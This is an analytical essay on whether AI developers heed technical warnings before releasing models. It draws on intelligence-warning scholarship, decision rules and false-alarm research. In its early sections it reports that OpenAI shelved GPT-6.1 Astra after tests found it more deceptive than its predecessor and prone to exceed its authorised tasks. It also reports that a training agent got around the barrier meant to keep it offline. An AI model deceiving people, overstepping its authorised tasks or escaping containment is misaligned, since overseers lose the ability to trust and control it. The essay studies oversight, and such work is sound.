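# Do decision-makers heed technical warnings of rising capability before they release an AI model?

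## What is a warning of rising capability, and what counts as heeding it?

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had shelved the planned October release of its AI model GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the company had found in its own tests that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and prone to act beyond its authorised tasks.

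In intelligence work, a warning is an analyst's judgement, given to someone who can act on it, that a harmful development is likely enough to need a decision. The development may be a missile programme abroad. For an AI developer, a company that trains models and sells access to them, it may be a model that has become good at breaking into computer networks. The United States founded the CIA after Pearl Harbor and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence after the attacks of 11 September 2001, both times to strengthen warning, according to an essay by Bjørn Grønning and Stig Stenslie of the Norwegian Intelligence School for KCSI, a centre for the study of intelligence at King's College London.

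For *The Warning Renaissance*, a monograph for the US National Intelligence University, Proctor (2024) reviewed the literature, consulted practitioners and found little consensus on what counts as a warning. Some features recur, however. Warning analysts look for events that are possible and would do great harm, whereas ordinary analysis looks for the most likely course of events. A warning must also be explicit enough for the recipient to recognise it as one. It aims to persuade, which is in tension with the rule in most Western services that intelligence officers do not recommend policy.

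### Capability, behaviour and process

A *capability warning* concerns what an adversary or an AI model can do or soon will be able to do. For decades, US intelligence warned American leaders about North Korea's early nuclear programme, and the country tested a weapon in 2006. Similarly, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, the model before the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, had reached the "critical" level in cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, it could find unknown security holes and devise attacks on secure systems without a person guiding each step, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

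A *behaviour warning* concerns what a model tends to do, such as exceeding its instructions or misreporting its work. The findings on GPT-6.1 Astra are behaviour warnings.

A *process warning* is about inadequate testing, monitoring or security, regardless of how capable the model is. On 20 September 2026, Mint reports, an OpenAI agent in training got around the barrier that should have kept it offline. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. An engineer who told management that this was too slow would be giving a process warning. A developer may act on one kind of warning but not another, so the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence about behaviour warnings but only slight evidence about capability warnings.

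Intelligence analysts have long distinguished capability from intent, and most treat a threat as the two combined. Intent is hard to warn about, partly because a foreign leader may not yet have decided anything when the analyst has to write. Michael Handel, a scholar of surprise attack whom Proctor cites, concluded that it is safer to plan around what the enemy can do. But Cynthia Grabo, who wrote a standard handbook on warning, observed that nearly all Western nations have at some time grossly misjudged other powers' capabilities as well as their intentions. With an AI model on general release, much of the relevant intent belongs to the users, and evaluators cannot inspect it beforehand, which is a reason to give capability warnings particular weight.

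### Levels and trends

A capability warning can be about a level, meaning what a model can do now, or about a trend, meaning what it will be able to do later (for example, within a year) at the present rate of progress. A warning about a trend is easier to dispute because it rests on a series of past measurements and the assumption that the series will continue, whereas a warning about a level rests on a test that someone can repeat. But a warning about a trend provides lead time, the interval between the warning and the moment at which action would come too late.

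The time left to prepare depends heavily on how fast a capability grows. Suppose, for example, that a measured skill doubles every six months, the dangerous level is four times the present one, and the necessary safeguards take nine months to build. Two doublings take twelve months, which leaves a lead time of three months before work must begin. If the skill in fact doubles every four months, it will reach the dangerous level in eight months, and the work is already a month late. If it doubles every eight months, there are seven months to spare. An analyst who waits for a test to confirm the dangerous level will be certain of it, but the safeguards will then be nine months late.

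Developers differ from states here because a developer can postpone its own launch, whereas a government cannot postpone its adversary's weapon. If a warning about a capability level comes late, the only consequence may therefore be a delayed launch. Postponing the launch does not address use of the model inside the company, or a rival that reaches the same level.

People can also stop noticing a trend. Proctor describes what warning professionals call the creep of normalcy, in which a threat grows so slowly that analysts get used to each step and lose sight of the total. The political scientist Robert Jervis found it in the CIA's work on Iran before the Shah fell in 1979. Protests had been growing for a long time without toppling him, so analysts did not see a further increase as significant. Staff who compare each AI model only with the one before it could likewise miss how much capability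 has risen in total.

The more certain a warning is, the less room there tends to be to act on it. A US defence handbook that Proctor discusses describes a "decision space" that narrows as a threat becomes more likely and less ambiguous. Similarly, Langan-Riekhof and Lin (2026) argue in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* that once a technology is in use, it may be too late to shape its applications or prepare for the consequences.

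### The release decision

A release decision is a decision about whether to give people outside the developer access to a model. It usually also covers who gets access and with which safeguards. For instance, a developer might offer a model with strong hacking skills to a few vetted security firms and give the public a version that refuses requests for help with hacking.

Companies divide the work differently, but similar roles recur. Evaluators test what the model can do and how it behaves. Some work outside the company. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated attacks, for example. Safety staff judge the results, usually against a safety framework, which is the developer's published policy on dangerous capabilities. It sets capability thresholds, the levels at which such capabilities trigger stated safeguards or a halt. Product staff plan the launch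 and know how a delay would affect the business; GPT-6.1 Astra was to go into both ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Executives normally make the decision, and a board of directors may question it or, in some companies, overturn it. The people who first raise a warning therefore often cannot stop a launch themselves and have to rely on decision-makers who did not run the tests.

A model can also do harm before its release. Developers use their models in their own work, for example to write code or run experiments, and this internal deployment may begin long before outsiders get access or may continue even if the release is shelved. The safety standard for internal use can also differ from the standard for release. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told CNBC that the company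 wants development to be safe in either setting but has an "extremely high bar" for models it ships to users.

### The steps of heeding

Heeding a warning means receiving it, weighing it, and either letting it change the decision or rejecting it for stated reasons. In *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts*, Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019) ask why governments notice and accept some warnings of war but ignore, disbelieve or fail to act on others. Their question implies a sequence in which someone sends the warning and the right person receives it, believes it, gives it priority and acts on it in time. The CIA has called this sequence a fragile chain, because the warning fails if any one step fails.

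An analyst fails to send a warning when they keep the judgement to themselves or bury it so deep in a long assessment that no reader recognises it as a warning.

Receipt of a warning can fail for very small reasons. In the summer of 2015 the FBI learned that hackers linked to Russian intelligence had entered the network of the Democratic National Committee, the body that runs the US Democratic Party. Ikani (2025) recounts in *Beyond the binary* that an FBI agent called the committee's switchboard in September and asked for its cybersecurity team. The committee had no such team, so the operator put him through to the help desk. An employee who spoke to him later doubted that he was from the FBI and wrote only a mild memo, so the warning had by then been received but failed at the next step, belief.

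People may believe a warning and still put other work first. Two exercises in 2016 showed British officials that the country could not cope with a severe pandemic, and a parliamentary inquiry concluded after COVID-19 that long-term preparedness was constantly giving way to short-term demands. A warning can also come too late. The final messages about a Japanese attack reached Pearl Harbor on the morning of 7 December 1941, when an effective defence may no longer have been possible even if everyone had believed them.

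### When a refusal counts

Scholars disagree about whether a warning must lead to action to succeed. Proctor found that in the older literature, much of it about surprise attack, a warning succeeds only if it leads someone to act, while the practitioners he consulted overwhelmingly said that it should prompt a decision. He sides with the practitioners because an analyst whose success depends on action has become an advocate for a policy. In the KCSI essay, too, a conscious and informed decision not to respond is enough. Erik Dahl, a scholar of intelligence failure, has cautioned against too low a standard and believes that analysts should push harder when leaders do not listen.

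His worry is fair, because almost any neglected warning can be described afterwards as a considered refusal. The best protection is to ask for reasons that existed at the time and that answer the content of the warning. For example, an evaluator might report that a model can find serious software flaws. An executive who releases it anyway because a second test showed that the flaws were already public has heeded the warning, though the executive may still turn out to be wrong. If the executive releases it because the launch date is fixed and never replies to the evaluator, the executive has not heeded the warning, even if nothing bad follows.

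The outcome is a poor guide to whether decision-makers heeded a warning. They may dismiss a warning and still escape harm because an adversary changes its mind, hackers never try the model, or a shortage of computing power delays the launch. Harm can also follow a warning that was taken seriously. Before the Yom Kippur War of 1973, Israeli leaders received warning but held back from mobilising, partly because they feared that mobilisation would prompt Egypt and Syria to prepare for war, and partly because of the cost to the economy. If those were their reasons, they weighed the warning and took a risk that turned out badly.

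### Ikani's typology

Ikani, who works at Leiden University, argues that people label a warning a "success" or a "failure" afterwards, usually without stating a criterion. She grants that this simple division gives clear feedback and makes it easy to assign praise or blame. Her main objection is that if analysts saw the threat and reported it well, and leaders ignored them, calling the whole process a failure directs reform at the part that worked. It can also lead to overcorrection. For example, the French and German governments doubted American warnings that Russia would invade Ukraine in 2022, in good part because they remembered the false intelligence about Iraq's weapons.

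Ikani replaces the division with grades for a warning process along three dimensions. The analytical dimension covers whether analysts understood the threat accurately and early enough. The process dimension covers whether the warning reached the right people in usable form. The political dimension covers how receptive those people were, though she acknowledges that they may dismiss a warning "on substance". She grades each dimension as a full success, near success, moderate success/failure, significant failure or complete failure. A near success can include small errors and delays that leave time to act. In a significant failure, the warning is vague, comes too late for the full range of responses, or prompts only limited action. She applies the scheme to three cases.

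| Case | Analytical | Process | Political |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 in the United Kingdom | Significant failure | Complete failure | Significant failure |
| Russian interference in the 2016 US election | Full success | Significant failure | Moderate success/failure |
| EU before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 | Moderate success/failure | Near success | Significant failure |

The Crimea row shows how the scheme identifies a failure that more spies or faster reporting would not have fixed. An EU consulate reported troop movements on the peninsula, and the Polish and Swedish foreign ministers stressed the danger in the EU's highest foreign policy forum, but their colleagues attributed their concern to hawkishness towards Russia.

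The political column is inconsistent. Its top grade requires only that decision-makers accept a warning and consider acting, but its lower grades depend on how much they did. A government that believed a warning but had no means of responding would be graded a complete failure. Read literally, the lower grades would also mark down the executive with the second test. For release decisions, it is better to follow her remark about dismissal on substance and to grade how decision-makers weighed a warning separately from how they responded.

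### The counting problem

All three of Ikani's cases concern threats that came true. This is typical of the literature and makes it hard to say how often leaders ignore warnings. Failures tend to be visible because they lead to deaths, hearings and resignations; the head of Israel's military intelligence, for example, lost his post after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Successful warnings may leave no public evidence, because the attack did not happen or the file is still secret. Mary McCarthy, whom Ikani quotes, argues that most successful warnings look like false alarms, since they gave leaders time to avert the threat.

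The public record can greatly overstate how often leaders ignore sound warnings. Suppose leaders heed 80 of 100 sound warnings and ignore 20. Inquiries and journalists reveal 18 of the 20 ignored warnings, but only 8 of the 80 heeded ones become public. A historian who works from the public record will find 26 cases and conclude that leaders ignore about 69 per cent of sound warnings, when they actually ignore 20 per cent.

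Hindsight distorts how we judge the quality of past warnings as well as their number. Christoph Meyer of King's College London, one of the three scholars who framed warning as persuasion, doubted that so many good, timely warnings could have been ignored. The university's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded* records his suspicion that the literature overrates the warnings and underrates the difficulty of knowing whom to believe. The count should also include false alarms, which can do as much harm as missed threats. For example, the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 after its intelligence services warned of weapons that did not exist.

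For AI developers, the bias may hide either heeded or ignored warnings. A company can fix a problem before launch and tell nobody, which hides a heeded warning. But it can also advertise its caution, which a secret service normally cannot do. An ignored warning may stay hidden unless an incident or a departing employee exposes it. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* describes the shelving as a rare case of a major developer withholding a model on safety grounds. Such cases could be rare because there are few serious warnings, because staff quietly resolve many of them, or because executives override many of them. Distinguishing these explanations requires knowing how often evaluators raised a concern, which developers seldom publish.

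## When is it reasonable to discount a warning?

Decision-makers can believe a warning and still be right to release the model. Acting on a warning has downsides, many warnings turn out to be false, and the person who gives one may want more caution than the decision-maker does. Each of these can justify giving a warning less weight. How much less depends on how large the downsides are, how often warnings are false, and how much more caution the person giving the warning wants.

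### Weighing delay against harm

Suppose evaluators warn that a new AI model will cause serious harm if the developer releases it as planned. Let p be the probability that they are right, L the cost of the harm, and C the cost of postponing the launch to add safeguards. Delay seldom removes the whole danger, so let e be the share of the harm that it averts. Releasing now has an expected cost of pL. Delaying costs C for certain and leaves an expected harm of p(1 − e)L. Delay is therefore the cheaper choice when

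p > C/(eL).

*Cry Wolf or Equivocate* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) uses a simpler version of this rule, in which protection averts the whole loss. People should then pay for protection when the probability of the loss exceeds the cost of protection divided by the size of the loss.

Applying the rule requires the probability of harm after a warning, which depends on how common such harm is and how reliable the evaluators are. Suppose 5 per cent of comparable models would cause the harm, and the evaluators issue warnings for 80 per cent of these dangerous models (their hit rate) and 20 per cent of the harmless ones (their false-alarm rate). Of 1,000 models, 50 would be dangerous and 950 harmless, so the evaluators would issue 40 correct warnings and 190 false ones. The probability of harm after a warning is therefore 40 out of 230, or about 17 per cent. This calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard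 formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence.

If delay costs 10, the harm costs 100 and delay averts 80 per cent of it, the developer should delay when the probability of harm is above 10/(0.8 × 100), or 12.5 per cent. The numbers are illustrative, but a single change can easily reverse the decision.

| Change to the example | Probability after the warning | Bar for delay | Cheaper choice |
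|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 12.5% | Delay |
| The false-alarm rate is 40%, not 20% | 9.5% | 12.5% | Release |
| Only 2% of comparable models are dangerous | 7.5% | 12.5% | Release |
| A rival's launch doubles the cost of delay | 17% | 25% | Release |
| A rival's model offers the same dangerous help, so delay averts only 40% of the harm | 17% | 25% | Release |

A high proportion of false warnings does not by itself justify ignoring warnings. In the original example, about five in six warnings are false, but the developer should still delay release whenever it receives a warning.

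The rule also makes it easier to check an executive's reasons for rejecting a warning. The executive can say whether they dispute the probability or size of the harm, the losses from delay or the value of the safeguards, and the evaluator can answer on that point. An executive who says the evaluators always worry is claiming that they have a high false-alarm rate, which someone can check against the evaluators' record.

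### Advice from an expert who wants more caution

An evaluator may care more about safety than the executive does, or may fear blame for missing a danger. The executive then has reason to suspect exaggeration, much as outsiders suspect AI companies of advertising when they warn about their own products. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modeled how much an expert in this position can credibly tell a decision-maker whose action affects them both. They showed that the expert in effect reports only a range within which the truth lies. Kono and Kandori (2021), in their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found errors in part of the proof but confirmed the theorem.

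In a common textbook version, the danger is a number between 0 and 1, and every value is equally likely. The executive wants the level of precaution to equal the danger, while the evaluator wants it to be 0.05 higher. Each has a loss equal to the square of the difference between the level of precaution taken and the level they wanted.

If the executive took exact figures at face value, an evaluator who found a danger of 0.40 would report 0.45 to get the precaution they prefer. The executive would expect this and subtract 0.05, the evaluator would add more, and the figures would end up conveying no information. Broad categories can remain credible, because exaggerating by a whole category would make the executive more cautious than the evaluator wants. With a bias of 0.05, at most three categories are credible.

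| Message | Danger it covers | Executive's best response |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Medium | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| High | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

An evaluator who finds a danger of 0.40 wants a precaution of 0.45. Reporting "medium" leads to a precaution of 0.30 and reporting "high" leads to 0.73, so the honest message, "medium", gets them closer to what they want. The cut-offs lie where the evaluator is indifferent between two neighbouring messages. The cut-off between "medium" and "high", for example, is 0.47, where the evaluator wants about 0.52, halfway between 0.30 and 0.73.

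Each category is 0.2 wider than the one below it, or four times the bias, so the most alarming message is the least precise. "High" covers more than half the scale, and an executive who hears it is right to respond with 0.73 rather than the maximum. Even with this discount, the advice is worth having, because the three messages reduce the executive's average squared error by about 81 per cent compared with no advice. If the bias falls to 1/100, seven categories become credible. If it is 1/4 or more, the evaluator cannot credibly convey anything.

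An executive who discounts the evaluator's alarm because of bias should, for the same reason, discount reassurance from staff who want to launch. If a product manager prefers a precaution 0.05 lower than the executive does, the categories are reversed and "low" covers everything from 0 to 0.53.

The model makes strong assumptions. The evaluator knows the danger exactly, both sides know the size of the bias, and the evaluator can send any message without penalty, and no one can check it. The two sides also interact only once, so the evaluator has no reputation to protect. Real evaluators often advise the same executives on successive launches, and they can usually show some evidence.

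The result changes when the evaluator can show evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Crawford and Sobel's approach with one that Grossman and Milgrom began in 1981, in which people can withhold verifiable information but cannot lie. Under the second approach, an evaluator with very alarming results will show them. The executive can infer that an evaluator who shows nothing has milder results, so the evaluator with the next most alarming results has a reason to show theirs too, and so on down the scale. For example, if an evaluator says that a model can break into a company network, they can hand over the log of a successful attack and let a sceptical engineer rerun it. If the attack works again, the model can do it, whatever the evaluator's motives. The evaluator might still leave out tests that the model failed, so the executive should ask for a list of every test.

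### Repeated false alarms

Even an unbiased evaluator can lose credibility if its past warnings were wrong. This is called the cry-wolf effect. Some false alarms are also harmful in themselves, such as the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range missiles. The KCSI essay argues that false alarms can also make an intelligence service more reluctant to warn next time, because they damage its reputation.

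Some loss of trust is reasonable, because each false alarm is evidence of a higher false-alarm rate, but that evidence is usually weak. In the worked example, even if the evaluators are exactly as reliable as the executive thought, with a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent, the chance that five successive warnings will all prove false is about 38 per cent. If their false-alarm rate were 40 per cent, the chance would be 61 per cent. Five successive false alarms are thus only about 1.6 times as likely with the worse evaluators, so an executive who stops listening after such a run has overreacted.

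Breznitz (1984), in *Cry Wolf*, studied the effect of false alarms in the laboratory. Participants expected an electric shock and received three successive warnings before it was due. In one design they had three minutes to protect themselves, and most of those who did so acted as soon as the first warning began. Breznitz reported that false alarms affected both fear and protective behaviour. He also varied the timing of the warnings and the probability of the threat, and tried to restore credibility by explaining why the false alarms had occurred. However, waiting a few minutes for a shock has little in common with spending weeks on a launch decision.

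Bolton and Katok's experiment is closer to an executive's position. Students played 100 rounds of a game in which they could pay a fixed cost for protection or risk losing 100 tokens. Some saw the probability of a loss in each round, some saw only a recommendation, and others saw both or neither. When protection cost 75 tokens, taking the risk was the sensible default, just as a launch normally goes ahead. A forecast was therefore useful only if players could use it to identify the rounds in which they should pay for protection.

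Bolton and Katok found that probabilities were better than recommendations at getting players to depart from the default when they should. Recommendations suffered more from the cry-wolf effect, which the researchers attribute to the false certainty of recommendations. Players who saw both got most of the benefit of each. In a second study, the researchers explained how they had derived the recommendation, but found little evidence that this could replace the probability. An evaluator who writes only "do not release" may therefore lose more trust after a false alarm than one who also gives a probability of 17 per cent.

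About 75 per cent of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, according to *Cry Wolf Effect* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019). This figure is the false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that prove false. It differs from the false-alarm rate in the worked example, which is the share of harmless cases that trigger a warning.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, they estimated 12 to 29 per cent more deaths and 14 to 32 per cent more injuries, other things being equal. False alarms and lead time had effects of about the same size. They concluded that the National Weather Service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by detecting fewer tornadoes to reduce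 false alarms. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, forecasters have since raised their threshold for warning, and now miss more tornadoes and give people less time to take cover.

Simmons and Sutter measured casualties and did not observe whether people had stopped sheltering. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked 804 people what they had done during 17 recent weather events. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to protect themselves. They estimated that when the ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds of taking any action were about 18 per cent lower. But the number of false alarms people thought they had experienced did not predict what they did. Nearly two thirds believed that false alarms were very rare, although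 the ratio was above 50 per cent in most areas. People seem unlikely to lose trust because of false alarms they had not noticed, so some other difference between the counties may explain part of the result. Only 11 per cent of the households in the sample responded, and Trainor and colleagues urge significant caution.

Lim and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States and found that a county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to act. The sample was not ideal for detecting an effect, since the average ratio was about 87 per cent and roughly 30 per cent of participants lived in counties where every warning had been false. But Lim and colleagues also cite an experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn in which fewer false alarms did not significantly improve compliance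 with winter weather warnings, and Trainor and colleagues list earlier studies of hurricanes and floods that found no effect.

The evidence does not support a general claim that people stop listening after a few false alarms. Householders may also be a poor guide to how executives respond, because executives can ask an evaluator what went wrong. However, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, report that high false-alarm rates have caused cry-wolf behaviour among professionals in health care and systems monitoring, and that investigators have partly attributed some aircraft collisions to such behaviour.

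People also disagree about what counts as a false alarm. In interviews by Trainor and colleagues, 41 per cent described a reasonable warning of something that then did not happen, while 35 per cent described a warning without good cause, including a few who thought forecasters had lied. *False alarms and near misses* (2023), a briefing note on hazard warnings, says that the public sometimes confuses false alarms with near misses and advises forecasters to explain why each occurs. AI developers could make the same mistake. Suppose evaluators correctly find that a model can write working attack code, the developer releases it, and a criminal's attempt to use it fails by luck. An executive who records this near miss as a false alarm will overestimate the false-alarm rate and discount the next warning too heavily.

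### Limits of the defence

The decision rule gives a fair answer only if the person using it estimates the cost of delay (C) and the harm (L) fairly. The executive who estimates the cost of delay usually also bears it, through lost sales or a smaller bonus, while much of the harm falls on strangers. In the worked example, raising C from 10 to 14 changes the decision from delay to release, and few outsiders could tell which figure was right. An executive might also count only the company's share of the harm. If that share is a quarter, L falls to 25 and the bar rises from 12.5 to 50 per cent.

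A loss to the company is not always a loss to society. When a customer moves to a rival, the rival gains what the company loses. But delay may also deprive users of real benefits, such as help finding and repairing flaws in their software. The developer can guard against a biased estimate of C by recording it before the test results arrive, when nobody yet knows which figure would favour the launch.

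Irreversible harm is a further difficulty for the rule. A developer can reverse a decision to delay, but it cannot recall copies of a model after publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The rule also compares average losses, which makes sense when a company or a society can absorb a loss and make it up elsewhere, but a catastrophe may leave no later decisions to average over. A developer that accepts a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe at each launch has about an even chance of causing one within 35 launches.

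When the possible harm is very large, even a reassuring test may not be enough to justify release. Suppose the harm in the worked example is set at 1,000 instead of 100, which lowers the bar to 1.25 per cent. The evaluators miss one dangerous model in five, so a model they do not warn about still has a 1.3 per cent chance of causing the harm. By the rule, the developer should delay even without a warning, and it needs a test that misses fewer dangerous models. But few people can tell a probability of 1.3 per cent from one of 1.2 per cent, so the rule's answer here is more precise than anyone's estimates.

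A developer also rarely has to choose between launching today and a long delay, because it may be able to run more tests first. In the case where a rival's launch has doubled the cost of delay to 20, the probability of harm is 17 per cent. This is below the bar of 25 per cent, so the rule favours release, at an expected cost of 17.4. If the developer can first run a second test with the same hit rate and false-alarm rate, a second warning would raise the probability of harm to 46 per cent, and the developer should delay. If there is no second warning, the probability would fall to 5 per cent, and the developer should release. This plan has an expected cost of 12.3, so the second test is worth running if waiting for it costs less than about 5.

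A limited release may also be better than full release or full delay. Suppose offering the model only to vetted customers costs 3 and prevents half the harm. Limited release then has an expected cost of 11.7, compared with 17.4 for full release and 23.5 for full delay. A warning too weak to justify delaying the launch can therefore still justify limiting who gets access.

Waiting for a second test is much less useful if that test is likely to repeat the first one's mistakes, for instance because the same team uses the same method. Waiting can also use up the time available to respond, which is a greater danger for a government watching an adversary's missile programme than for a developer that can postpone its own launch.

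## How are indications and warning systems designed?

The designers of a warning system must first decide which signs to watch for and how much each should count. Since the start of the Cold War, intelligence services have done this by listing the likely signs of an attack in advance and watching for them, a practice they call indications and warning. The best-known account is *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002), a shortened version of the classified handbook Grabo wrote in the early 1970s after more than twenty years as a US warning analyst. NATO, the United Nations and some companies use similar methods. *Total Warning* (De Valk, 2023) divides these methods into four steps: defining the problem, writing scenarios, choosing indicators, and planning how to collect information on them.

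### From a feared event to a list of signs

De Valk recommends defining the feared event in one statement of who might do what, when, where and why. In his fictional example, the Dutch military moves to bring the Atlantic islet of Rockall under Dutch sovereignty, against British interests. The analyst then writes a few scenarios, usually including the most likely and the most dangerous.

For each scenario, the analyst works backwards to the steps that must come first. An army that means to attack must supply its units, move them or at least put them on alert, and give the order. Grabo defines an indicator as a step that an adversary must or may take, and an indication as evidence that the adversary is taking it. The analyst may break a general heading such as mobilisation into a dozen or more specific items, so that collectors know what to look for.

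Analysts compile these lists from logic, long-standing precedent, the adversary's military doctrine and its behaviour in recent crises. Crises that ended in war are the most useful, because in other crises nobody can be sure which preparations were real. After the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, for example, US analysts refined their lists for the Soviet bloc.

Older lists also sorted indicators by how long before an attack they should appear. Analysts gave this up because the intervals varied too much. Some of the units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had moved to the border in early May, whereas the Soviet Union prepared to invade Hungary in 1956 in a few days. De Valk still has analysts put the indicators in sequence, which is reasonable if they use the sequence to see which step should follow which and not to predict the date of an attack.

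The analyst also needs to know what is normal, since armies call up reservists and move tanks in quiet years too. Grabo advises keeping files on exercises, alert procedures and past crises. She also recommends a chronology that lists unusual events by the date they happened, not the date the report arrived. This may reveal that steps that seemed unrelated began at about the same time. In her view, a long run of correct reports that all is normal proves little, because things are normal about 95 per cent of the time and an office that received no information could issue the same report and usually be right.

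An adversary can also change the baseline on purpose. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, recounts that Egypt began holding yearly exercises near the Suez Canal in the late 1960s. By October 1973, when Egypt attacked, Israeli analysts had come to expect a surge of troops there.

Finally, someone has to collect the information. Most versions of the method that de Valk describes limit the list to six to ten critical indicators, and collectors concentrate on the part of each that best meets the tests for a good indicator. Grabo's lists were much longer, and she admits that collectors had little reason to consult them. When something ominous begins, a collector needs specific guidance on what to look for locally and relief from routine requests.

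### What makes an indicator diagnostic

An indicator is diagnostic if seeing it should change the analyst's view of which scenario is under way. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing how often collectors see the indicator before an attack by how often they see it in quiet periods. If they see a call-up of reservists before 60 per cent of attacks and in 20 per cent of quiet periods, the ratio is 3. Even an alarming indicator doesn't help the analyst tell whether an attack is coming if its ratio is 1, because collectors see it equally often in both cases.

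De Valk lists seven tests for a critical indicator: it should be collectable, early, distinctive, conditional, diagnostic, unambiguous and identifiable. By "conditional" he means that the threat cannot materialise without that step, and by "distinctive" that the indicator fits only one scenario. An indicator can easily pass one of these two tests and fail the other. An army must fuel its vehicles before it attacks, for example, but it also fuels them for exercises. If collectors see fuelling before every attack and in half of all quiet periods, the ratio of the two rates is only 2. A sign that they see before only 10 per cent of attacks, but in 1 per cent of quiet periods, has a ratio of 10.

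There is also a trade-off between early signs and distinctive ones. Russia set up field hospitals near the Ukrainian border only days before its invasion in February 2022. Its earlier troop movements gave more notice but could have had other explanations.

The absence of a sign is also evidence, but it is weak if collectors would probably have missed the sign anyway. Suppose they detect live ammunition being issued before 40 per cent of attacks and in 10 per cent of quiet periods. Detecting it is then four times as likely before an attack as in a quiet period. Failing to detect it is two thirds as likely, which lowers a 5 per cent probability of attack only to about 3.4 per cent. Grabo stresses that even a major crisis may involve only a small fraction of the steps on a full list, and that collectors will see fewer still.

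De Valk contrasts critical indicators, which are meant to limit false alarms, with the "suspicious" indicators that suit airports, which are meant to limit missed threats. When airport staff notice a suspicious sign, they first look for an innocent explanation. If they can't find one, they usually do a technical inspection, and they warn or act only if the suspicion remains. This works well where checking is quick and inexpensive. An AI developer could similarly run a broad automated test on every model and study more closely any that do well on it.

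### Judging the indicators together

Suppose an attack is coming in 5 per cent of comparable periods, so the prior odds are 1 to 19. Analysts see a call-up of reservists, an issue of live ammunition and a sudden ban on leave, with likelihood ratios of 3, 4 and 2. If the signs are independent of one another, both when an attack is coming and when it is not, Bayes' rule lets the analysts multiply:

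(1/19) × 3 × 4 × 2 = 24/19

Odds of 24 to 19 correspond to a probability of 24/43, or 56 per cent.

But a large exercise could produce all three signs. Suppose they all reflect the single fact that the army is assembling, which is four times as common before an attack as in quiet periods. The odds of an attack are then 4 to 19, a probability of 17 per cent. If the threshold for acting is 25 per cent, as it was for the developer whose rival had just launched, counting the signs as one piece of evidence rather than three reverses the decision. Evaluators of AI models can also mistakenly count the same evidence more than once. If three hacking tests all reward the same skill, passing all three is little more evidence than passing one.

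The ratios are also uncertain because wars are rare, which leaves analysts few cases for estimating the ratios. If each true ratio is a third lower than analysts believe, three independent signs give a probability of 27 per cent instead of 56. US analysts tried to quantify such relationships during the Cold War. Ramsey and Boerner presented *A Study in Indications Methodology* as a first experiment in measuring how patterns of indicators relate to different types of hostile action.

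Counting the indicators that have appeared is a poor substitute for this kind of judgement. If a list has 50 indicators and each appears in one quiet week in ten, about five will appear in an average quiet week. Grabo writes that merely ticking off indicators has never produced a warning.

She wants analysts to infer unseen activity from the activity they can observe. A conventional military analyst accepts that a unit has mobilised only when there is evidence about that unit. A warning analyst who learns that one unit in the crisis area has issued ammunition infers that others probably have too. The conventional approach can be very slow. US analysts took ten months to accept that the first two North Vietnamese regiments had arrived in South Vietnam in the winter of 1964–65. But the warning analyst's inference is unsafe if the observed unit is only on exercise, so it still depends on a good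 baseline of normal activity.

Analysts can judge warning signs together only if someone sees all of them. Before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, one group of US analysts followed the Soviet Union and Berlin while another followed Latin America. Much of the research that might have connected odd Soviet behaviour with Cuba came only after the crisis.

### Reporting at graded levels

Warning specialists usually distinguish strategic from tactical warning. Strategic warning is the earliest judgement that an attack is probable, and it may come weeks or months ahead. Tactical warning, for example from radar, comes when forces are already moving towards their target. Ramsey and Boerner expected tactical warning of a strike on the United States to leave a few hours at most. Grabo emphasises that strategic warning need not include a date, since analysts can be right that an attack is coming without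 knowing when.

Many services use a finer scale. De Valk describes one that uses colours to show how close a scenario is to its end state. For new technology, the US Defense Intelligence Agency borrowed terms from weather forecasting: futures, watch, warning and alert. A change of grade gives decision-makers an obvious moment to consider a response, especially if they have agreed beforehand what each grade should trigger. AI developers' safety frameworks use capability thresholds in a similar way.

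Even a good report is useless if it doesn't reach the right people. Grabo (1972) recounts in *A Handbook of Warning Intelligence* that at least two US groups were compiling signs of communist military activity by early 1949. By the spring of 1950 these groups were gravely concerned, but policymakers probably never saw their informal reports. After North Korea attacked the South that June, US agencies set up a joint committee that met weekly and issued numbered reports.

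### Capabilities as evidence of intentions

Under an old military rule, intelligence officers should estimate what an enemy can do, not what it intends. Grabo accepts this rule for field commanders, who must prepare for whatever enemy forces could do, but rejects it for national intelligence, because governments expect to hear what is likely to happen. She also disputes that capabilities are always easier to judge than intentions. During the wars in Vietnam and Laos, US analysts could often foresee an offensive several days ahead without knowing whether the communist units could carry it out.

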